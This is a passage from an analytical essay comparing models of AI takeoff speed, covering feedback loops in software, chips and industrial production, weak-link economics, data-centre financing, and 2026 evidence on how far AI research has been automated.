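A full round of the software loop takes longer than the three months for a training run. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies first run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. Refining an existing model, however, takes much less time than training a new one.

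Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would last about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to start later, with improved algorithms and chips.

A short calculation gives this limit. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and uses the algorithms and chips available when it starts. Its effective compute is then proportional to

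$$T e^{-gT}$$

where $T$ is the length of the run and $g$ is the combined growth rate of software efficiency and operations per dollar. This is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI's estimates are that software efficiency grows threefold a year and operations per dollar 1.35-fold, so $g$ is $\ln 3 + \ln 1.35$, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length would be about a month. An acceleration would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their training runs.

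Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) gives two estimates of how much retraining would slow a software-only takeoff. The simpler one assumes that software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the overall pace, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable AI with half the compute, instead of a better AI with the same compute. The overall pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

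The effect of retraining depends on how fast progress would accelerate without it. If software had to double only once for the pace of progress to double, retraining would raise that to two doublings. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, about 20 doublings are already needed, so one more would make little difference.

Forethought's other estimate comes from a simulation in which AI takes over research when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the compute goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in the model, depending on the length of the original training run.

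| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day original run | With retraining, 100-day original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes takeoff two to three and a half times as long here because training times have not shortened as much as research has sped up. The 100-day case makes sense if AI takes over research suddenly. If AI takes over gradually, the 30-day case is more realistic, because developers would probably have moved to shorter runs by then, as the calculation of the best length suggests. Both estimates assume that developers can finish training sooner by using more chips at once. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

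### Limits to parallel research

Research itself includes steps that have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that takeoff models wrongly assume that any number of AI researchers can work at the same time. Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. For example, an accurate factory simulator lets engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another on the production line.

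If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

The idea production function gives the condition for software progress to accelerate when the constraint is the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. If this number is proportional to $S^{\kappa}$, where $S$ is the level of software, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{\kappa\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates only if $\kappa$ (kappa) is greater than $1/r$. Each doubling of software therefore has to raise the useful number of researchers by more than 78% if $r$ is 1.2, or by more than 41% if $r$ is 2.

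Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast this limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

The limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once may start high, because copies of an AI can share code and results without years of education. For now, though, copies also share the same biases, which makes a large group less useful. The limit applies to the number of researchers rather than their ability, so AI that became better at choosing experiments could keep speeding up research after extra copies had stopped helping.

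### Chip design and the returns to hardware research

A chip company can start making a new design within weeks, but the design has little effect until there are many chips. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that making as many AI chips as already existed would take about a year. At the recent pace, it would take about seven months, which is how long the stock of AI computing power has been taking to double. Improvements to chip-printing machines take longer, because companies such as ASML have to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them.

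The evidence that this loop is strong comes from the history of Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). They read its figures as showing that halving the cost of computing took only 0.2 doublings of cumulative research, compared with 3 for an equivalent gain in the whole economy and 2 to 10 in agriculture. The computing figure corresponds to an $r$ of 5, close to Davidson's 5.2. Both estimates describe the same industry, so their agreement doesn't show that AI could repeat the industry's record.

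Forethought adjusts the figure for a future in which AI does the research:

- Human thinking is only about 60% of the input to hardware research, and AI would replace only that part. This lowers $r$ from 5 to 3.
- Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which raises $r$ to about 6.
- The easier improvements run out, which lowers it to about 4.

Forethought then lowers its estimate of $r$ further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but it still expects $r$ to be comfortably above 1. It estimates about a 65% chance that this loop could sustain an acceleration.

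High returns would also make AI reach those limits sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology, and by about six before reaching a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. If $r$ stayed at 5, a 2.5-fold increase in cumulative research would use up the first two orders of magnitude, and a 16-fold increase would use up all six. A loop with an $r$ of 5 could therefore be very strong briefly and then stop contributing.

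The historical returns may also overstate the effect of research. Chips improved while companies were building new factories and new generations of equipment, and an AI that only designs chips would not speed up this work. The 60% adjustment accounts for inputs other than thinking, but not for the time factories need to adopt a new process. If designs improved much faster than factories could change, many designs would become obsolete before anyone made them.

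### Chip production and the industrial explosion

Forethought is most confident about the loop in which AI and robots build chip factories, giving an 80% chance that it could sustain an acceleration alone. If robots do all the work, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. This gives an $r$ of 1 before any improvement in technology, and better robot designs would raise it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

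Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops together. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough to cause acceleration would be about 97%. Forethought's 90% estimate is lower because some problems would affect several loops at once. For example, if extra computing power did little to make AI more intelligent, improving chips and making more of them would both help less.

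Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of rapid growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to start after AI has sped up its own research, because physical work is harder to automate. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply by comparing the output of American manufacturing with the value of its factories and machines. At current rates, manufacturers need about two years to produce goods worth as much as their physical capital. Better management by AI could reduce this to about a year, although elsewhere in the paper they conclude "a few years". They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling in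 the number of robots takes 12 months, the sixth takes less than four months, and the number of robots grows 64-fold in about three and a half years.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot output has been doubling about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision gears that slow a motor down currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times current output.

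Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar growth rate from government tables that record what each American industry buys from every other. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year if it used existing production methods and reinvested all its output, or in well under two years after accounting for construction delays. Reaching that pace would take time, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has few of the machines needed to build robots. Even if AI could do all human work today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

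A simple equation shows why construction delays slow this kind of growth without stopping it. Suppose each machine makes 0.8 new machines a year, and each new machine starts work after a delay of $\tau$ (tau) years. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$g = 0.8\,e^{-g\tau}$$

| Delay before a new machine starts work | Time to double |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
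| 2 years | 22 months |

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because much of the material arrives late in the project. Binder thinks robots working around the clock might finish a factory in three to six months.

But an average factory may be a poor guide to a chip factory. A commenter on Binder's post argued that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck, because it is very complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital such an economy needs, and that building more factories in advance can make up for long waits, but acknowledged not having studied the chip industry in detail. This matters for AI takeoff because the economy as a whole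 could double every year while the supply of advanced chips grew more slowly.

Because of these delays, takeoff may not be continuous. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves by about three orders of magnitude before its progress slows. AI progress speeds up again only when better chips and new factories arrive.

### Investment, data centres and the money to build them

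OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas shows the scale of the investment loop. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its construction time at about two years and its cost at $32 billion. Larger projects take longer to plan and build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

Computing capacity can grow quickly despite long construction times if companies start each larger project before they finish the last one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies can't respond quickly to a surprise, so in a takeoff that lasted a year, nearly all the new computing power would come from data centres already under construction when it began.

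Companies therefore have to pay for data centres before they know what AI will earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Together, they would then need savings, loans or new investors to cover the difference. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

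AI data-centre construction and financing showed signs of strain in the autumn. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that at least 47 large US data-centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year. Shares in CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, fell by 23.6% in one week in October, and some of its bonds traded at prices that implied a serious risk of default. SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group, and Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, postponed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public.

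McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local opposition also stopped 16 American data centres in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The planned investment of $64 billion would have paid for about 1.5 gigawatts of server power, at the typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, so cancellations on this scale would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it.

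The size of the economy is a longer-term limit. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. For the stock of AI computing power to keep growing 3.3-fold a year while operations per dollar improve 1.35-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year. If US output grew by 5% a year in money terms, this spending would pass 10% of output in a little over two years and exceed total output in about five. Drawing on the whole world's output would delay that limit by less than two years.

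At some point before then, spending on chips could grow only as fast as output, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume in their condition for explosive growth. Computing power would then grow by about 40% a year unless AI raised output or improved chips faster than in the past. So far, there is little sign of that extra output. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 economic indicators.

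The investment loop can therefore help more if AI takes over its own research while spending is still more than doubling each year, because AI researchers will then have a rapidly growing supply of chips for experiments and training. If it does so after spending has reached its limit, they will depend much more on improving software, at least until AI has made the economy larger.

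## Tasks that AI cannot do and their effect on growth

More chips don't help much if AI still depends on people for part of the work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. An AI laboratory has the same problem if AI writes and runs all the experiments but people still choose them. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

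### Unlimited AI labour and a tenth of the tasks

Weak links matter when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is below 1. Suppose AI can do a share $f$ of research tasks and $L$ people do the rest. AI labour $E$ is the number of people who could do the same amount of work. In Tadepalli's model, research effort is then

$$R=\left(f^{1/\sigma}E^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-f)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

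provided that AI puts at least as much labour into each of its tasks as people put into each of theirs. The same formula works for an economy, with output in place of research effort. With unlimited AI labour, the first term disappears, which leaves the same kind of ceiling as in the Full Takeoff Model:

$$R_{\max}=\frac{L}{(1-f)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The table shows research effort when AI can do 90% of the tasks and everyone moves to the other 10%. Research effort is 1 when people do all the work. Tadepalli takes his elasticity of 0.61 from GATE, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the economy.

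| AI labour as a multiple of human labour | Research effort, elasticity 0.61 | Research effort, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 68 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 363 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 367 | 27 |

With an elasticity of 0.61, going from 1,000 times as much AI labour to an unlimited amount less than doubles research effort. Cutting the human share of tasks from 10% to 5% would raise the ceiling on research effort almost sixfold. Once AI labour is plentiful, automating more tasks increases research effort much more than adding AI workers does.

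### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links will make growth accelerate slowly. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half with 0.5, and more than triple it with 0.75.

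These gains are smaller than the ceilings in the table partly because workers displaced by AI don't move to other tasks. If 10% of tasks remained human, all tasks cost the same and the elasticity were 0.3, output would rise 2.7-fold if the displaced workers stayed idle and 27-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. The small gains therefore apply to the period before workers change jobs.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that, in the past, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT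 estimated, machines' estimated minimum advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their simulation contains a feedback loop in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

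*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. But people who accept that weak links limit growth can still disagree about how soon AI will remove them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Even the faster version of Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that AI will improve machines no faster than the computer industry did. Their results show how slowly growth would accelerate if automation continued at historical rates, but they don't show that it will continue at those rates.

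### How fast the human share has to shrink

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough relative to the growth of AI labour. The formula for research effort shows how fast that is. If $h = 1-f$ is the human share, human tasks stop holding back research when

$$-\frac{\dot h}{h} > (1-\sigma)\frac{\dot E}{E}$$

Research effort then eventually grows as fast as AI labour, as it would if AI did every task. Whether growth explodes still depends on whether the feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns.

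| Growth of AI labour | Required yearly fall in the human share, elasticity 0.61 | Required yearly fall, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 24% | 38% |
| Tenfold a year | 59% | 80% |

The stock of AI chips multiplied by software efficiency has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. If the human share of tasks shrinks more slowly than the condition requires, those tasks limit the pace of growth, and adding more AI labour has less and less effect.

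Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold. Suppose the human share keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes if

$$\frac{g_L+x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}>1$$

where $x$ is the yearly rate at which the human share shrinks, $g_L$ is how fast people improve at their tasks, and $g_Y$ is the initial growth of output. They set $\sigma$ at 0.3, $g_L$ at 0.5% and $g_Y$ at 3%, so $x$ has to exceed 1.75%. It is 1.7% in the private-business version, just below the threshold, and 4% in the computer version. Even the private-business version eventually reaches growth of 19% a year, but the transition takes a very long time.

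If some tasks can never be automated, $h$ stops shrinking and the condition eventually fails. If people must always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.3, infinite automation of the rest would raise output 3.6-fold under Jones and Tonetti's formula. After that, output per person grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

If some tasks always require people, growth cannot accelerate forever, but takeoff could still be fast. In the private-business version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether or not AI can eventually do every task. In a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.61, research effort could rise more than 100,000-fold even if people always had to do 1% of the tasks.

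The hardest tasks to automate may be rare in AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An AI company could automate its research without automating any of these.

### Efficiency and capability in an AI laboratory

Tadepalli asks whether AI could remove the weak links in its own research quickly enough to cause a software intelligence explosion. His model holds the number of people and chips fixed. AI improves in efficiency, which is how much research each chip does on the tasks AI can already perform, and in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

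If only AI's efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research effort. If only its capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. For example, if AI supplies nine times as much labour as people do, total labour is ten times what people supply alone. Research effort reaches this tenfold limit when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and automating more tasks does not increase it further.

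Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. The efficiency returns are the same quantity as $r$ in software-only models. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both returns to be greater than 1.

For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of the work AI does with a given amount of compute (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year). In continuous growth rates, this is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

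Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the time people took on METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability returns are

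$$r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}=\frac{1.31\times0.46\times1.93}{0.39\times0.86}\approx3.5$$

Here $k$ describes how quickly longer tasks become rarer, $s$ is the share of progress that comes from software instead of compute, $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

| Quantity | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a value above 1 |
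|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

AI progress explodes in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough for an explosion but efficiency doesn't. Only efficiency improves fast enough in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

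He is more confident that efficiency is the main obstacle, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

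Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency growth averages four very different figures. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running openly available models, which alone would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. A sixth goes to an estimate of algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, which alone would put them at only 0.10. Leaving out that estimate raises the average result from 1.07 to 1.26. The small margin above the threshold therefore depends on how much weight scale-dependent improvements should get.

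The capability estimate is also fragile, since Tadepalli estimates $k$ from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Using Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 would reduce them to about 1.9, still above 1. Weak links this strong are therefore not enough to prevent an explosion if AI keeps taking over research tasks at the rate he estimates.

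That rate is much faster than any in Jones and Tonetti's history of automation. In Tadepalli's calibration, software progress alone reduces the human share of AI research by about 69% a year, while the human share of tasks in American private business has shrunk by less than 2% a year since 1950. Both rates could be right, because the first is for computer-based tasks that METR can score automatically and the second is for a whole economy.

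Besides leaving out experiment compute, Tadepalli counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, and he assumes that people always do some of the tasks. His model is therefore unsuited to the usual starting point of software-only models, in which AI does all the research.

### Full automation at the start or a gradual approach

Davidson and Houlden's software-only model starts when AI can already do every research task, so they don't need an elasticity of substitution between human and AI tasks. They do need to estimate how much research speeds up at the start. The Full Takeoff Model instead covers the period in which AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing 100%, and research speeds up along the way.

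The difference depends on how much of the acceleration comes before AI automates the last tasks. The table gives research effort as a multiple of what people achieve alone, with AI labour fixed at 1,000 times human labour.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity 0.61 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 207 | 27 |
| 99% | 959 | 614 |
| 100% | 1,001 | 1,001 |

With an elasticity of 0.61, research effort is 207 times the human level when people still do a tenth of the tasks. A model that starts at full automation would miss most of this acceleration or wrongly place it all on one day. With an elasticity of 0.3, almost all the gain comes while AI takes over the last tenth of the tasks, so a sudden start is a better approximation. A lower elasticity, which makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, thus delays takeoff but can make its final stage more abrupt.

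Neither approach predicts when full automation will happen. AI could do most of the research for many years before it does all of it, even if takeoff then lasts only a few months.

### What AI could do in research in 2026

By 2026, AI had taken over much of the engineering in AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people its author meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague instruction, refined another OpenAI model after that model's main training.

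Choosing and pursuing research ideas has been harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

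The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the budget for running the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

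Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But in October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* found a similar weakness. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. No model met its standard for staff on any task.

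These results are evidence that full automation has not happened as of 2026. They don't show that it is far away, since the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude led had risen to 26% by August. Anthropic estimated this share by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and using its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain.

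If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks, research effort could rise at most 2.2-fold with an elasticity of 0.61, even with unlimited AI labour. Davidson and Houlden's median is an eightfold speed-up when AI takes over everything. But 26% is not a direct measure of $f$, because Claude also helps people with work it doesn't lead.

Anthropic's figures also provide a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that people led fell from 99% to 74% in five months, and at that pace it would halve in about a year. Tadepalli's calibration implies that the human share halves every three to four months when both software and compute improve. Using Anthropic's rate, and still attributing 46% of the progress to software, gives capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45. Five months of one company's ratings is too little data to be conclusive, particularly if Claude can do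 more than Anthropic lets it lead, but the result suggests that capability, as well as efficiency, might be an obstacle.

### Research skills that race ahead of economic ones

AI might become able to do the tasks that limit its own research while remaining unable to do most of the tasks that limit the economy. The software feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, whereas raising economic output takes broad ones.

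*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that a company trying to win the AI race has little reason to automate jobs outside AI R&D yet, except to earn or raise money. On this view, much of the economy's automation could come late and then happen quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues show when faster research would not speed up broader progress. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by 1.2%. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, because 1.2 is greater than 1. But suppose each 1% improvement also reduces the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so their growth slows even while AI research speeds up.

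Weak links can also cut short an acceleration within AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. A spurt is most likely to come from work that is easy to test, such as making finished models cheaper to run, while new model designs are more expensive to test.

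A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. For example, AI used only to improve its own benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in fields where data are scarce.

Economy-wide models can leave out this sequence if they automate research and other work together. Jones and Tonetti use a single automation process for goods and ideas, so AI research in their model can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy. Their forecast of slow output growth could be right even if AI research accelerated sharply.

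## Why the predicted durations differ

Takeoff forecasts differ partly because the models time different events. The table compares five of them.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Compute | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% of them | Responds to AI through chip research and output | Median of 2.9 years |
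| GATE (2025) | The run begins in 2025, with AI able to do 10% of all tasks | No set end | An imaginary planner buys as much as is worthwhile | World output grows by 23% in 2027 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI does all AI research | One year later | Fixed | 57% chance of at least three years' progress |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | AI can replace a company's programmers | Superintelligence | Grows along a preset path | Within one year in 26% of simulations, within three in 43% |
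| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | Growth becomes infinite in the equations | Grows with output and chip research | About six years |

### Which figures measure the same thing

The Full Takeoff Model and Davidson and Houlden's model describe consecutive periods. By the time AI could do every cognitive task, it could also do all AI research, which is the starting point of the software-only simulation. Someone could therefore expect both that three years will pass before full automation and that the following year will bring another three years' worth of progress. Davidson's 2023 forecast covered both periods, and the blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives its estimates as about three years for the first and up to one year for the second.

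The two models cover similar distances in effective compute. Three years of progress in the software-only model is a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude, and the median gap in the Full Takeoff Model is 3.3 orders of magnitude. The software-only model is faster over about the same distance, crossing it within a year in 57% of simulations, while the Full Takeoff Model takes a median of 2.9 years.

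Two of the models also use the median scenario in *AI 2027* as a reference point. In a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than that scenario at 20%. The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast. Compute grows in the AI Futures Model but stays fixed in Davidson and Houlden's model, which may explain part of the difference.

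GATE's main results are growth rates, so its takeoff duration has to be inferred. The AI Futures Model's developers report that GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median inputs. If AI can do about 30% of tasks in 2027, when growth passes 20%, automating the remaining 70% takes about seven years. But GATE's tasks include physical work, which the Full Takeoff Model excludes from its definition of 100% automation.

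Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic output, and the same simulation can count as fast for AI's abilities but slow for the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the Full Takeoff Model gives a 74% chance of a slow takeoff by this definition, even though its median time from 20% to 100% automation is under three years. The chance is 49% with a lower median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations.

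The six-year duration in the last row of the table is the hardest to compare with the others because it ends at a mathematical singularity. AI that is a thousand or a million times better would arrive before then.

### Four orders of magnitude, one change at a time

A common distance makes it easier to see what each assumption does. Suppose AI has to gain four orders of magnitude of effective compute and $r$ is 1, so that software on a fixed stock of chips improves at a steady rate. If $g_S$ is the growth rate of software and $g_P$ the growth rate of the stock of chips, the time needed is

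$$t=\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{g_S+g_P}=\frac{9.21}{g_S+g_P}$$

Software that triples each year has a $g_S$ of 1.10, and a chip stock that grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate, has a $g_P$ of 1.19. An eightfold initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden's median, raises $g_S$ to 8.79.

| Software progress | Chips fixed | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |
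| Eight times as fast | 1.05 years | 0.92 years |

Growing compute shortens the predicted duration by more than four years when software improves at its recent pace, but by only about six weeks when software initially improves eight times as fast. The same chips arrive each year in both cases, but the faster software loop finishes before many of them are installed.

This calculation assumes that new chips enlarge training runs but don't speed up research. If they also run more AI researchers, and lambda is 0.6, the times with growing compute fall to 2.3 years for slow software and 0.72 years for fast software. Growing compute then shortens both times by a larger percentage, but still by much more for slow software (73%) than for fast software (31%). If the stock of chips grew by only 35% a year, perhaps because spending could no longer grow faster than the economy, the times would be 6.6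 years and 1.01 years, even closer to the times with fixed chips.

The returns to research matter in a similar way. In the next table, as before, lambda is 0.6 and new chips only enlarge training runs.

| Returns to research (r) | No initial speed-up, chips fixed | No initial speed-up, chips growing | Eightfold speed-up, chips fixed | Eightfold speed-up, chips growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34 years | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
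| 1.0 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 1.05 years | 0.92 years |
| 1.5 | 3.8 years | 3.1 years | 0.48 years | 0.47 years |

Growing compute shortens takeoff by 86% when $r$ is 0.7 and there is no initial speed-up, but by only about 2%, or four days, when $r$ is 1.5 and the initial speed-up is eightfold. Growing compute also makes the predicted duration less sensitive to $r$. Without an initial speed-up, the gap between the slowest and fastest cases is 30 years if compute is fixed and less than two years if it grows.

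This pattern is stronger for larger gains. When $r$ is 1, growing compute reduces the time needed by the same percentage whatever the size of the gain. With an $r$ of 0.7 and an eightfold speed-up, it cuts the time for a gain of two orders of magnitude from 12 months to about nine, and for eight orders of magnitude from 50 years to 6.5. Software progress slows as it continues here, so growth in compute eventually accounts for most of the progress. With an $r$ of 1.5, a gain of eight orders of magnitude takes about seven months, and growing compute shortens that by less than a day.

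These numbers don't include any limit on software, and 3.3-fold growth could not continue for long without much more money. Still, the AI Futures Model shows the same effect in a full simulation. Its developers say it gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than their earlier *AI 2027* model, because compute grows in the new model.

Economy-wide feedback therefore affects the predicted duration most when the software feedback loop is weak. Holding chips fixed is a reasonable simplification for someone who expects a large initial speed-up and an $r$ well above 1, but it leaves out most of what determines the duration if they expect neither.

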